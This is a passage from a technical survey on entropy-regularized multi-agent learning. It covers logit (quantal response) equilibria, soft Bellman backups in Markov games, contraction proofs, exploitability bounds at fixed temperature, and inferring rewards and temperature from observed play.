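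A follow-up by an overlapping group addresses the gap between the modelled response and the real one. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, reverse the order, so that the agent chooses a as a reply to b. They warn that the agent could learn a model of ideal opponents that bears little relation to the real ones, because the opponents have no access to the agent's conditional policy and may learn something else. Acting on such a model can go badly. Their value function, rewritten with τ, is

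V = log Σ P(b) exp(V(b)), where V(b) = τ log Σ exp(Q(a,b)/τ)

and P(b) is the frequency with which the opponents have actually played b. P serves as a reference policy, and a KL penalty holds the opponent model close to observed behaviour. The inner step still lets the agent reply to a b that it cannot see when it acts. In the version with neural networks, the agent draws a guess at b from its model and replies to the guess.

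PR2 is still used as a baseline. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds discrete-action versions with the response model at τ = 1, and states that the model comes from the agent's own value estimates and need not match what the opponents do. In the matching game, such an agent expects its partner to match it with probability 0.731, whichever option it picks, but a partner who splits evenly between A and B matches it only half the time.

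## The equilibrium that soft learners aim at

The averaged backup takes the other agents' policies as given, but those agents compute their own policies from values that depend on the first agent's policy. When all the policies stop changing, each agent plays the softmax reply to the others' policies, which is the definition of a logit equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, though learners may not reach it.

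### Definition and existence

Take a game with one state and one step. Write u_i(a, π₋ᵢ) for agent i's expected payoff from action a when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. A profile π is a logit equilibrium at temperature τ if, for every agent i and every action a,

π_i(a) = exp(u_i(a, π₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(u_i(b, π₋ᵢ)/τ),

with the sum over agent i's own actions b. The unknown policies stand on both sides, as in the zero-sum case. With a single agent, the right-hand side contains no policies and the definition reduces to the ordinary softmax.

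In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, defection yields 1 + q more than cooperation when the other player cooperates with probability q. The equilibrium satisfies q = 1/(1 + exp((1 + q)/τ)), which gives q = 0.463 at τ = 10, 0.227 at τ = 1 and 0.100 at τ = 0.5. Cooperation is worse whatever the other player does, but it keeps some probability at every positive temperature because an exponential is never zero.

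Economists call this solution the logit form of quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined the wider class, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and expect the same of everyone else. The exponential is one of several rules that players could follow. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, compare it with Luce's older rule, which picks actions in proportion to their payoffs. With payoffs of 2 and 1, Luce's rule picks the better action with probability 2/3, but adding 1 to both payoffs lowers this to 3/5, although the shift changes nobody's incentives. The logit rule at τ = 1 gives 0.731 in both cases. Luce's rule also fails for negative payoffs.

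A logit equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, a continuous map from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. Here the set consists of all profiles, each with one policy per agent. A policy is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Such lists form a closed, bounded and convex set, and so do combinations of one list per agent. The map replaces each agent's policy with its softmax reply to the others. It is continuous because expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and payoffs, and the softmax denominator is never zero. Its fixed points are exactly the logit equilibria.

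Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to the same map at τ = 0, because a best reply can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the other agents' policies, and several actions can tie. Proofs that a Nash equilibrium exists therefore need a different map or a theorem about set-valued maps. Brouwer's theorem also doesn't limit the number of fixed points.

### Entropy bonuses as payoffs

Now change the game by paying every agent for the entropy of its own policy:

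U_i(π) = Σ π_i(a) u_i(a, π₋ᵢ) + τH(π_i).

When the other agents' policies are fixed, the log-sum-exp identity applies to agent i, so the softmax over u_i(a, π₋ᵢ) is the only policy that maximises U_i. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game with bonuses exactly when every agent plays its softmax reply, that is, when the profile is a logit equilibrium of the original game.

In the prisoner's dilemma at τ = 1, each player earns an average payoff of 1.629 plus an entropy bonus of 0.535, for a total of 2.164. A player who switched to defecting every time would raise its payoff to 1.907 but lose the whole bonus, so the switch would leave it better off in the original game but worse off in the game that includes the bonus.

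In a one-step game, agent i's payoff could also include the other agents' entropies without affecting its choice, because it has no influence over them. A zero-sum game with entropy bonuses can therefore stay zero-sum if each side's payoff also subtracts the other's bonus. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version, which is the game of Savas and colleagues with equal temperatures. With several states, the extra term does affect an agent's choices, because the agent can steer play towards states where its opponent has more or less room to randomise.

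### Random shocks in place of bonuses

McKelvey and Palfrey derived the equilibrium from statistical models of choice, without reference to entropy. In their model, each player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. A player sees its own shocks but knows only the distribution of the other players' shocks, so their choices look random to it. In equilibrium, its beliefs about those choices match the actual choice probabilities. Goeree and colleagues trace the idea to Harsanyi's 1973 work on games in which players have small pieces of private information about their payoffs.

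As Gao and Pavel recalled, independent Gumbel shocks with scale τ give the softmax probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that such a shock is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/τ)). The highest total is below x only if every total is, so its distribution is a product:

Π exp(−e^(−(x−u(a))/τ)) = exp(−e^(−x/τ) Σ e^(u(a)/τ)) = exp(−e^(−(x−V)/τ)),

where V is the soft value τ log Σ exp(u(a)/τ). The highest total has the same Gumbel distribution as a single shock, moved up by V. Integrating over the shock of one action a gives the probability that a wins, which is exp((u(a) − V)/τ), the softmax probability.

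The same calculation explains why noise and entropy lead to the same formula. A Gumbel shock has mean 0.577τ, so the highest total averages V + 0.577τ. By the log-sum-exp identity, V is the average payoff of the chosen action plus τH(p), where p is the softmax policy. The shock on the chosen action therefore averages τH(p) more than an ordinary shock. This entropy bonus is the agent's average gain from picking actions when their shocks happen to be high. In the earlier example with Q = (1, 0.5, 0) and τ = 1, it is 1.020.

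*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that a QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any normal-form game unless the distribution of the shocks is restricted enough. Goeree and colleagues reply with an example. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2, and only the worse action has a shock. If this shock is 2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise, its mean is zero, but the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. This can't happen if the shocks are independent and have the same distribution, because the player then picks the better of two actions at least half the time. The objection doesn't apply to a soft Q-learner, because its designer has already fixed the choice rule as a softmax.

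### Three ways to value the next state

In a Markov game, the value of an action includes what happens afterwards. Averaged over the other agents' actions, it is

Q̄_i(s,a_i) = E[ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′) ].

Even when every agent plays the softmax over these values in every state, the policies depend on the definition of the continuation value V_i(s′). Different definitions generally give different equilibria in games with several states, but they all give the same equilibria in a one-step game because there is no next state.

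One option is the hard maximum, V_i(s) = max Q̄_i(s,a). It describes an agent that randomises now but expects to choose its best action at every later step, while the others keep randomising. Q-learning with softmax exploration uses this target.

Another possible value is the softmax average, V_i(s) = Σ π_i(a|s) Q̄_i(s,a). The agent expects to go on randomising and counts only the rewards. SARSA with a softmax policy uses this value on average. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) arrived at it by splitting each player into separate agents, one for each point at which the player may have to decide. A player's agents share the same payoffs, but each makes its own noisy choice. McKelvey and Palfrey call the result an agent quantal response equilibrium. Later definitions for Markov games often take the same approach. For example, *Multi-Agent Adversarial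 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *EvoQRE* (2026), a traffic simulation paper by Pham, Tran and colleagues, both apply a softmax to expected returns.

The 1998 paper applied the model to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. In a short version, player A can take 4 dollars, leaving 1 for B, or pass. Player B can then take 8, leaving 2 for A, or pass, which gives A 16 and B 4. A perfectly rational B would take, so a perfectly rational A would take first. At τ = 4 dollars, B passes with probability 0.269. Passing is then worth 5.77 to A, and A passes with probability 0.609. A passes more often than not because B might pass by mistake, though this can look like generosity. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the model could account for behaviour in their earlier centipede experiments without assuming altruism, as previous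 explanations had. Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of players take at the first move in longer laboratory versions.

The third option is the log-sum-exp, V_i(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q̄_i(s,a)/τ), which is the target of soft Q-learning with the averaged backup. The agent expects to keep randomising and to collect an entropy bonus at each step. The result is a soft Markov equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game in which each agent receives τH(π_i(·|s)) on top of its reward at every step. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, use this definition with τ = 1 and point out that earlier Markov versions of QRE do not use the log-sum-exp here. They study games in which each player moves through its own states and only the rewards link the players. On a 5 × 5 grid where two predators chase one prey, they inferred the predators' rewards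 from observed play. The resulting policies were at least two orders of magnitude closer to the observed ones, in KL divergence, than those from a method that ignored the link between players. This supports modelling the interaction but not the log-sum-exp itself, which the baseline also used.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists under all three definitions when γ is below 1. Any profile determines agent i's continuation values uniquely. With the hard maximum or the log-sum-exp, they are the fixed point of a single-agent contraction against the other agents' policies. With the softmax average, they solve a system of linear equations, because the profile already fixes π_i. In each case the values change continuously with the profile, so the softmax replies do too. *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) proves existence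 for every finite discounted game and shows that the limits of these equilibria as τ falls to 0 are Nash equilibria from every state.

Even for a single agent, the definitions differ in how many solutions they allow. The log-sum-exp and the hard maximum each have one, but the softmax average can have two, as Asadi and Littman's two-state example shows.

### One good action or ten slightly worse ones

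In a larger version of the earlier two-door example, an agent with τ = 0.1 and no discounting chooses between two moves. The first leads to a state with one action worth 1, and the second to a state with ten actions worth 0.9 each. Under the log-sum-exp, the second state is worth 0.9 + 0.1 log 10 = 1.130, so the agent prefers it. Under either the hard maximum or the softmax average, that state is worth 0.9.

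The agent makes the first move with probability 0.731 if it uses either of those two values, but with probability 0.214 if it uses the log-sum-exp, which lowers its expected reward from 0.973 to 0.921. The preference reverses when τ log 10 exceeds the 0.1 difference in reward, at about τ = 0.043. With a hundred actions, it would reverse at about τ = 0.022.

A third state separates the hard maximum from the softmax average. It has one action worth 1 and nine worth 0.8.

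| Continuation value at τ = 0.1 | One action worth 1 | Ten worth 0.9 | One worth 1, nine worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maximum | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Softmax average | 1 | 0.9 | 0.890 |
| Log-sum-exp | 1 | 1.130 | 1.080 |
| Log-sum-exp with KL penalty, uniform reference | 1 | 0.9 | 0.849 |

The softmax average lowers the third state's value because the agent will often pick one of the nine worse actions, while the log-sum-exp raises it because the entropy bonus more than makes up for these mistakes.

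As with the two doors, under a KL penalty to a uniform reference policy a state no longer gains value from having several equal actions, and the probability of the first move returns to 0.731. But the number of actions can still affect a state's value. In the third state, the agent incurs a penalty for shifting probability away from the nine worse actions, so the state's value is lower than under any of the other three definitions.

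Pham and colleagues define their equilibrium with the softmax average, and then treat an agent's reply in it as the optimal policy under entropy bonuses. The two are the same for one step, but over two steps they can be as different as 0.731 and 0.214. A learner that backs up entropy bonuses will therefore generally not aim at the equilibrium they define.

### Choosing moves or choosing whole plans

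The preference for ten actions looks less odd if the agent makes both decisions at once. It then chooses among eleven options, one worth 1 and ten worth 0.9, and an ordinary softmax picks the best one with probability 0.214. The log-sum-exp backup gives the same probability when the decision is split into two steps. The softmax average gives 0.731 in two steps, although the available outcomes are the same. McKelvey and Palfrey noted in 1998 that agent QRE depends on such details of how a game is laid out, and reported that its predictions match some experiments in which people played different layouts of the same game.

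Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, proves a general version of the one-step calculation for finite games in tree form in which no player forgets what it knew or did. A plan fixes a player's action at every decision point that the plan itself does not rule out. Hou shows that a softmax over plans produces the same play as entropy bonuses at each decision point, and that a log-sum-exp recursion computes this play. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points, while the recursion's computation grows with the size of the tree.

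However, Hou's bonuses differ slightly from those of a soft Markov equilibrium. Hou weights the bonus at each decision point by the probability that the player's own earlier moves allow play to reach it, regardless of chance and the other players. In a soft Markov equilibrium, the agent receives the bonus only if play reaches the state.

A three-player game from Selten, which Hou uses as a test, makes the difference visible. Player 1 chooses L or R. After L, player 2 either ends the game or hands the move back to player 1, who then chooses l or r. Player 1 therefore has three plans, "L then l", "L then r" and R. At very high temperatures the payoffs stop mattering, and the probability of L depends only on the definition:

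- A softmax over plans gives each plan 1/3, so player 1 chooses L with probability 0.667.
- With log-sum-exp continuation values, the later bonus of τ log 2 arrives only half the time, because player 2 ends the game half the time. The odds of L are 2^(1/2) to 1, a probability of 0.586.
- With the softmax average there is no later bonus, and the probability is 0.5.

Even at infinite temperature, "random play" can mean a uniform choice among plans or among moves, and soft Markov equilibrium matches neither.

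### Dynamic discrete-choice games

Econometricians reached the log-sum-exp recursion by modelling payoff shocks. They observe firms opening, closing or expanding, and want to infer the costs and profits behind these decisions. In a dynamic discrete-choice game, each firm privately observes a shock to each option's payoff before it moves. *Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2021) gives the usual definition of equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is a best response to its beliefs for almost every value of its shocks, and its beliefs match the probabilities that the other firms' best responses imply. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) likewise describes the equilibrium entirely through each firm's choice probabilities in each state.

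Before a firm sees its shocks in state s, it expects to receive the highest of the totals Q̄_i(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are Gumbel with scale τ, the earlier calculation gives

V_i(s) = E[ max { Q̄_i(s,a) + ε(a) } ] = τ log Σ exp(Q̄_i(s,a)/τ) + 0.577τ.

Shifting the shocks to have mean zero removes the last term and leaves the recursion for a soft Markov equilibrium. The firm chooses with softmax probabilities. A learner that earns entropy bonuses and a firm that receives private Gumbel shocks therefore reach the same equilibria when they move at the same times.

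Whether the preference for the ten-action state is a mistake depends on which of the two readings applies. For a firm, the shocks are real money. Ten options give it ten chances of a favourable shock, and it can expect 1.130 from the second state. A learning agent whose designer added the bonus to stabilise training gets no such gain, and its reward falls to 0.921. The softmax average suits a third case, in which the shocks are errors of judgement that make the agent choose badly and add nothing to its payoff.

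Observing equilibrium play may also not be enough to infer the payoffs. Liao and colleagues show that in a one-step zero-sum game where the players have m and n actions, the logit equations place only m + n − 2 linear conditions on the payoffs. With two actions each, there are two conditions on four unknown payoffs, so many games share the same equilibrium, and an observer needs to know more about the games' structure to tell them apart.

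### Why the backup contracts in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum Markov game a single value function V serves both sides. One backup computes, for each state s,

(TV)(s) = max over μ, min over ν of { Σ μ(a)ν(b) Q_V(s,a,b) + τ₁H(μ) − τ₂H(ν) },

where Q_V(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′). Savas and colleagues derive the contraction from two properties, that raising V never lowers TV and that adding a constant k to V adds γk to TV. A direct proof shows more clearly what the argument needs.

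Let V and W be two value functions that differ by at most ε in every state.

1. Each entry of the table Q_V differs from the same entry of Q_W by at most γε, because the rewards cancel and the rest is γ times an average of differences between V and W.
2. Fix any policies μ and ν. The expected payoff is an average of table entries, so it differs by at most γε. The entropy terms do not contain the value function, so they cancel.
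3. Let ν be the minimiser's best policy under W. Under V, the same ν gives at most γε more, and the minimum under V is no higher than that. Exchanging V and W gives the opposite inequality, so the two minima differ by at most γε. The same argument applies to the maximum over μ.

Hence TV and TW differ by at most γε in every state. The backup is therefore a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it from any start. The temperatures cancel in step 2, so the result holds for every positive τ₁ and τ₂, equal or not. It also holds at temperature zero, although the policies may not be unique in that case.

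Savas and colleagues also prove that the fixed point V* is the value of the whole game. If the maximiser follows its fixed-point policy, then in every state the expected payoff and entropy terms of one step, plus γV* at the next state, total at least V* at the current state, whatever the opponent does. Applying this inequality k times leaves an error of order γ^k, which vanishes as k grows, so the maximiser can guarantee at least V*. The same argument for the minimiser shows that the value is at most V*.

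The proof requires subtracting τ₂H(ν), which also changes the equilibrium. The opponent's entropy lowers the maximiser's payoff, so the maximiser avoids states in which the opponent has many equally good actions. At τ₂ = 0.1, ten such actions lower its payoff by 0.230. In a soft Markov equilibrium, each agent's payoff includes only its own entropy bonus, so the maximiser would have no such reason to avoid those states. But without the subtracted term, the two agents' values no longer sum to zero, and a single function V cannot represent both.

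### The step that fails in general-sum games

With general payoffs, every agent i has its own table Q_i. The natural backup takes the tables at state s as the payoffs of a one-step game, finds a logit equilibrium of that game, and gives each agent its log-sum-exp value there. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, since a small change in the tables changes each agent's payoff only slightly if every policy stays fixed. Step 3 fails because, although agent i still maximises over its own policy, the other agents' policies now come from their own tables and need not minimise agent i's value. When their Q-values change, their policies may shift in a way that raises or lowers agent i's value by far more than the original change.

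For example, suppose agent 1 has only one action and receives 10 if agent 2 plays X and 0 if agent 2 plays Y. If agent 2's Q-values for X and Y change from (0, 0) to (0.01, −0.01) at τ = 0.1, its probability of playing X rises from 0.5 to 0.550, and agent 1's value rises from 5 to 5.50. A change of 0.01 in each of agent 2's Q-values therefore changes agent 1's value by about 0.5, which is still about 0.45 after discounting by γ = 0.9. For small changes, the amplification factor before discounting is 5/τ, so it increases as the temperature falls.

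In a zero-sum game, the opponent's policy also shifts with the tables, but a small shift changes the player's regularised value very little because the policy already minimises that value. In the example, agent 2 optimises something unrelated to agent 1's payoff, so the effect of its shift on agent 1's value is not reduced in this way.

Learning can still converge without the contraction. In the example, agent 2's values do not depend on agent 1, so they can converge first. Agent 1 then learns in a fixed environment, and its values can converge too. Convergence is harder when each agent's values depend on the other's policy, because an error in one agent's values can change the other's policy and, in turn, cause a larger error in the first agent's values. If the one-step game has several logit equilibria, as the matching game does below τ = 0.5, the backup is also no longer a well-defined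 function, because the tables alone do not determine V_i(s). A small change in the tables can then make the chosen equilibrium disappear.

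## How far from Nash a fixed temperature leaves the agents

At a logit equilibrium with temperature τ, each agent plays a best response in the game with entropy bonuses. In the original game, it could usually still gain by moving probability towards its better actions. The most it could gain, called its exploitability, has an upper bound that depends only on the temperature, the number of actions and the discount factor.

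### An upper limit on the gain from deviating

Fix the other agents' policies at a soft Markov equilibrium. For any policy π of agent i, let J(π) be its expected discounted reward and B(π) its expected discounted entropy, so that the agent maximises J + τB. Let π* be its equilibrium policy and π′ any alternative. Then

J(π′) ≤ J(π′) + τB(π′) ≤ J(π*) + τB(π*) ≤ J(π*) + τ log|A_i| / (1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because π* is the agent's best policy in the game with bonuses. The third holds because the entropy at each step is at most log|A_i|. So no deviation can gain more than τ log|A_i|/(1 − γ), or τ log|A_i| in a one-step game. With four actions and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.139 for a single step and 13.9 at γ = 0.99.

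The same bound holds if the continuation value is the hard maximum or the softmax average. In both cases, a softmax choice loses at most τ log|A_i| in Q-value per decision, so the discounted sum of these losses is at most τ log|A_i|/(1 − γ).

In a one-step game, the agent's gain from deviating never reaches the limit. Its entropy is log|A_i| only when it plays uniformly, and a softmax agent plays uniformly only when all its actions have the same payoff, so it can't gain by deviating. For two actions whose payoffs differ by d, the gain is d/(1 + exp(d/τ)). This is largest at d ≈ 1.28τ, where it is about 0.278τ, compared with the general limit of 0.693τ. For ten actions, the largest gain is about 1.10τ, compared with a limit of 2.30τ.

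Learners stop before they reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers usually add a term to the bound for the remaining error. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proves that a player's exploitability is at most τ log|A_i| plus √2 times the size of a gradient that is zero at the logit equilibrium. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) gives a bound of the same form, but the logarithm is of the number of states times the number of actions, because the entropy is computed over the joint frequencies of states and actions.

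For two-player zero-sum Markov games, *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) bounds the sum of both players' gains from deviating by τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1 − γ). To keep the total below ε, the paper allows half of ε for the temperature and half for incomplete convergence, which requires τ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / (2(log|A| + log|B|)). With two actions each, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most about 0.00036, although single rewards range from 0 to 1.

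Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, studies games with a fixed number of steps H in which each player plays against its neighbours in a network and all the rewards sum to zero. The most any player can gain by changing only its own policy is at most τH log|A| plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs. Ma tested this on ten randomly generated games with three players, five steps, two states and two actions per player. At every temperature the exploitability fell and then levelled off, at a lower value for smaller τ. Smaller τ also required longer training, with a budget of 200,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and 20 million at τ = 0.001.

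### A zero-sum game at falling temperatures

The earlier test game pays the row player 2 or −1 in the first row and −1 or 1 in the second. Garrido-Merchán follows the game's logit equilibrium as the temperature falls. The table adds the sum of both players' possible gains and a row for τ = 0.5.

| τ | Row player's first action | Column player's first action | Summed exploitability | Upper limit |
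|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | none |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

The actual exploitability is between one-seventh and one-quarter of the upper limit. At τ = 1 the limit is uninformative because it is higher than the summed exploitability of uniform play, which is 0.50.

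As τ falls, the row player's probability moves steadily towards 0.4. The column player's starts at 0.5, crosses 0.4 at τ ≈ 1.23, drops to about 0.380 near τ = 0.5 and then rises again, so it is further from its Nash probability at τ = 0.2 than at τ = 1.

This happens because a softmax player chooses two equally good actions equally often. For it to play its first action with probability 0.4, the second action's payoff must be 0.405τ higher, since log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. This difference arises only if the opponent departs from Nash. The column player's probability of playing its first action must therefore be slightly below 0.4 for the row player to favour row 2, and the row player's must be slightly above 0.4 for the column player to favour column 2. At low temperatures each probability is about 0.08τ from 0.4, and the summed exploitability is about 0.32τ.

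How much a player could gain by deviating depends mainly on how far its opponent is from Nash. At τ = 1, the column player is closer to its Nash probability than the row player is, yet it could gain 0.173 by deviating, while the row player could gain only 0.022. At τ ≈ 1.23, the column player uses exactly its Nash probability but could still gain 0.2, because the row player plays its two actions equally often.

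### Low exploitability does not imply closeness to Nash

Even when an agent would gain little by changing its policy, its choice may matter a great deal to the others. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. An agent earns 0.01 for choosing X itself, plus 10 if the other agent chooses X. X is always the better choice for each agent, so both choose X in the only Nash equilibrium and earn 10.01 each. At τ = 0.1, each agent plays X with probability 0.525 and could gain less than 0.005 by deviating, but it earns only about 5.26. The agents come near the Nash equilibrium only when τ is well below 0.01.

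Murphy makes the same point with a two-by-two game that has one Nash equilibrium. In the opposite corner of the table, no player can gain more than 1 by deviating, yet the payoffs are very different from those at the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that this problem does not arise with a single agent. A single agent that can gain at most ε by deviating is by definition within ε of the best achievable value.

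An alternative is to measure distance between policies. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) considers this for games where players can rank outcomes but have no numerical payoffs, so a gain can't be computed. One version adds up the probability that a player gives to actions that are not best replies. This measure performs badly in the test game. At τ = 0.05, column 2 is slightly better than column 1, so all of the column player's 0.396 on column 1 counts as error, although the policy is within 0.004 of Nash. The measure is zero at the Nash equilibrium and jumps as soon as the opponent moves away from it. *Nash without Numbers* suggests replacing the exact best reply with a regularised one, which changes continuously.

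### Why the measurement must leave out the bonus

A researcher can also compute how much an agent could gain by changing only its own policy in the game with entropy bonuses. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest such gain the QRE-gap. The QRE-gap is zero exactly at a logit equilibrium, so it is the right quantity for checking whether an algorithm has converged, but it is a poor measure of the distance from Nash.

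In the test game at τ = 10, uniform play has a summed gap of 0.006 with the bonuses and 0.50 without them. At τ = 1 with the bonuses, the exact Nash equilibrium has a summed gap of 0.04 and the logit equilibrium has a gap of zero, which reverses their ranking in the original game. Comparing QRE-gaps across temperatures is also misleading, because each temperature defines a different game.

Reported values have the same problem. In the earlier three-action example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the soft value by 0.68 even though the policy's average reward rises. Garrido-Merchán attributes the drop to the loss of the entropy bonus, and he therefore recommends computing exploitability in the unregularised game.

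### Reward scale and effective temperature

The softmax depends only on the ratio Q/τ, so multiplying all rewards and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every softmax policy unchanged. This also holds in games with several states, because the soft value τ log Σ exp(Q/τ) scales by the same number. If the payoffs in the test game were five times as large and τ stayed at 1, the players would use the probabilities that the table gives for τ = 0.2.

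The effect of a temperature therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all rewards by 10 to stabilise training makes the agents behave as if τ were ten times higher. When agents have rewards on different scales, the same τ makes some play much more randomly than others.

The horizon also matters because Q-values add up rewards over time. Suppose one of two actions raises an agent's reward by 0.1 at every step from then on and changes nothing else. The Q-values differ by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. At τ = 1, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.731 when γ = 0.9 and more than 0.9999 when γ = 0.99. If the advantage lasts only one step, the probability is 0.525 for both discount factors. A longer horizon therefore lowers the effective temperature for decisions with lasting consequences and leaves it unchanged for the rest. Multiplying all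 rewards by 1 − γ, a common way to keep returns on the scale of one step, cancels this effect for lasting advantages. At γ = 0.99, it reduces the difference from 10 to 0.1 and the probability to 0.525.

### Recovering rewards and temperature from play

Inverse game theory studies how to infer players' payoffs from their observed behaviour. If the temperature is known, taking logarithms makes the logit equations of a zero-sum game linear in the payoffs. There are usually too few equations to determine the whole payoff table, so Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that play determines the weights if and only if the equations for the weights have full rank. Their method estimates the players' policies from observed actions, then finds the weights by least squares. If the rank condition fails, it returns a set of possible weights.

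In the test game, suppose an observer knows only that the payoffs have the form (a, −b; −b, b), and sees the probabilities 0.489 and 0.391. With τ = 1, the two equations are

- row player: 0.391a − 0.827b = −0.045
- column player: −0.489a + 0.534b = −0.443

and their only solution, up to rounding, is a = 2 and b = 1. An observer who wrongly assumed τ = 2 would double both right-hand sides and conclude that a = 4 and b = 2.

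*Blind Inverse Game Theory* studies the case in which the temperature is unknown. Nearly rational players with little at stake can then behave exactly like very random players with a lot at stake. The paper removes this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. The weights and temperature can then both be determined from play if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player does not play uniformly. The second condition is needed because in a game like matching pennies, the logit equilibrium is an even split at every temperature, so τ cannot be inferred from play.

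The estimator first finds the ratio of weights to temperature, then uses an assumed size for the weights to separate the two. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed plays. A wrong assumed size distorts the temperature estimate but has little effect on the relative weights. In a simulated game with 20 actions per player, the true size was 5 and the true temperature was 2. Assuming a size of 1 would give a temperature of about 0.4, but the relative weights stayed accurate for assumed sizes from a tenth of the true size to ten times it. An observer can therefore estimate players' relative priorities more reliably than how randomly they choose.

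### A player's own payoffs

Logit and Nash equilibria also differ in how they respond to a change in payoffs. In a two-by-two game where both players randomise at the Nash equilibrium, each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent, so they depend only on the other player's payoffs.

Take a version of matching pennies in which the row player gets 1 for a match and the column player gets 1 for a mismatch. Both play A half the time. Now raise the row player's payoff for matching on A from 1 to 4. At the new Nash equilibrium the row player still plays A half the time, and the column player reduces its probability of A to 0.2. The logit equilibrium behaves differently:

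| τ | Row player's probability of A | Column player's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 0.2 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 0.05 | 0.534 | 0.201 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The row player now plays A more often because its payoff from A is higher. The column player responds by choosing A less often, but its response is also a softmax, so it does not remove all of A's advantage. This own-payoff effect disappears at both extremes of temperature and is strong in between.

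### Laboratory evidence and the problem of fit

How people respond to such changes in payoffs is a natural test of the model. In 2007, Haile and colleagues listed successful applications of QRE to auctions, bargaining, coordination games and other experiments, where it often fit much better than Nash equilibrium. They quote Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), who wrote that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash".

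The model fits asymmetric two-by-two games less well. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) could not fit such games with a single logit parameter for both players and proposed a separate one for each. In an asymmetric matching pennies game, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks, but could fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion. These results support the idea that people choose better actions more often, but suggest that a single temperature does not fully explain their behaviour.

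Haile and colleagues' own objection, mentioned earlier, is that a good fit shows little unless the shocks are restricted enough. A QRE can still match any behaviour in which each action has positive probability if the shocks to a player's actions are only required to be independent, or only required to have the same distribution.

In the second case, the payoff to action 2 is 1 higher than the payoff to action 1, and the shock to action 2 is uniform between −11 and 11. The shock to action 1 is the same number plus 1.1, except that a total above 11 wraps around to the bottom of the range. Both shocks are then uniform with mean zero. But 95% of the time the shock to action 1 is higher by 1.1, which exceeds the payoff difference, so the player picks the worse action.

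Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent, identically distributed shocks, which rule out such constructions. Researchers also usually fit the same model to several versions of a game, which restricts the model further. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) replaces assumptions about shocks with direct conditions on the choice probabilities, and gives an example in which the resulting restrictions agree with laboratory observations.

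McKelvey and Palfrey analysed a three-by-three game in 1995, also discussed by Haile and colleagues, that shows how much the standard assumption rules out. Depending on the opponent's choice, one of player 1's actions gives a payoff of 0, −15 or −1, and another gives 1, 2 or 0. The second is always better, so at every temperature a logit player chooses the first less often than the second, and therefore less than half the time. With unrestricted shocks, a QRE could explain a player who chose the first action 90% of the time.

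The two sides agree on most of this. Haile and colleagues accept that the logit form is testable and say that their theorem is no criticism of QRE itself. They warn that much of the model's predictive power comes from the added assumptions, and that in a symmetric two-by-two game even the logit form may rule out few outcomes. The reply is convincing for studies that keep the shocks and the temperature fixed across several games, but less so when researchers choose a new temperature for each game or player.

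### An error to remove or a model to keep

Cen et al. and Ma treat the gap from Nash as an error. They use the logit equilibrium as an intermediate target because it is easier to reach, and choose τ for the accuracy they want. Other methods try to remove the gap by moving a reference policy.

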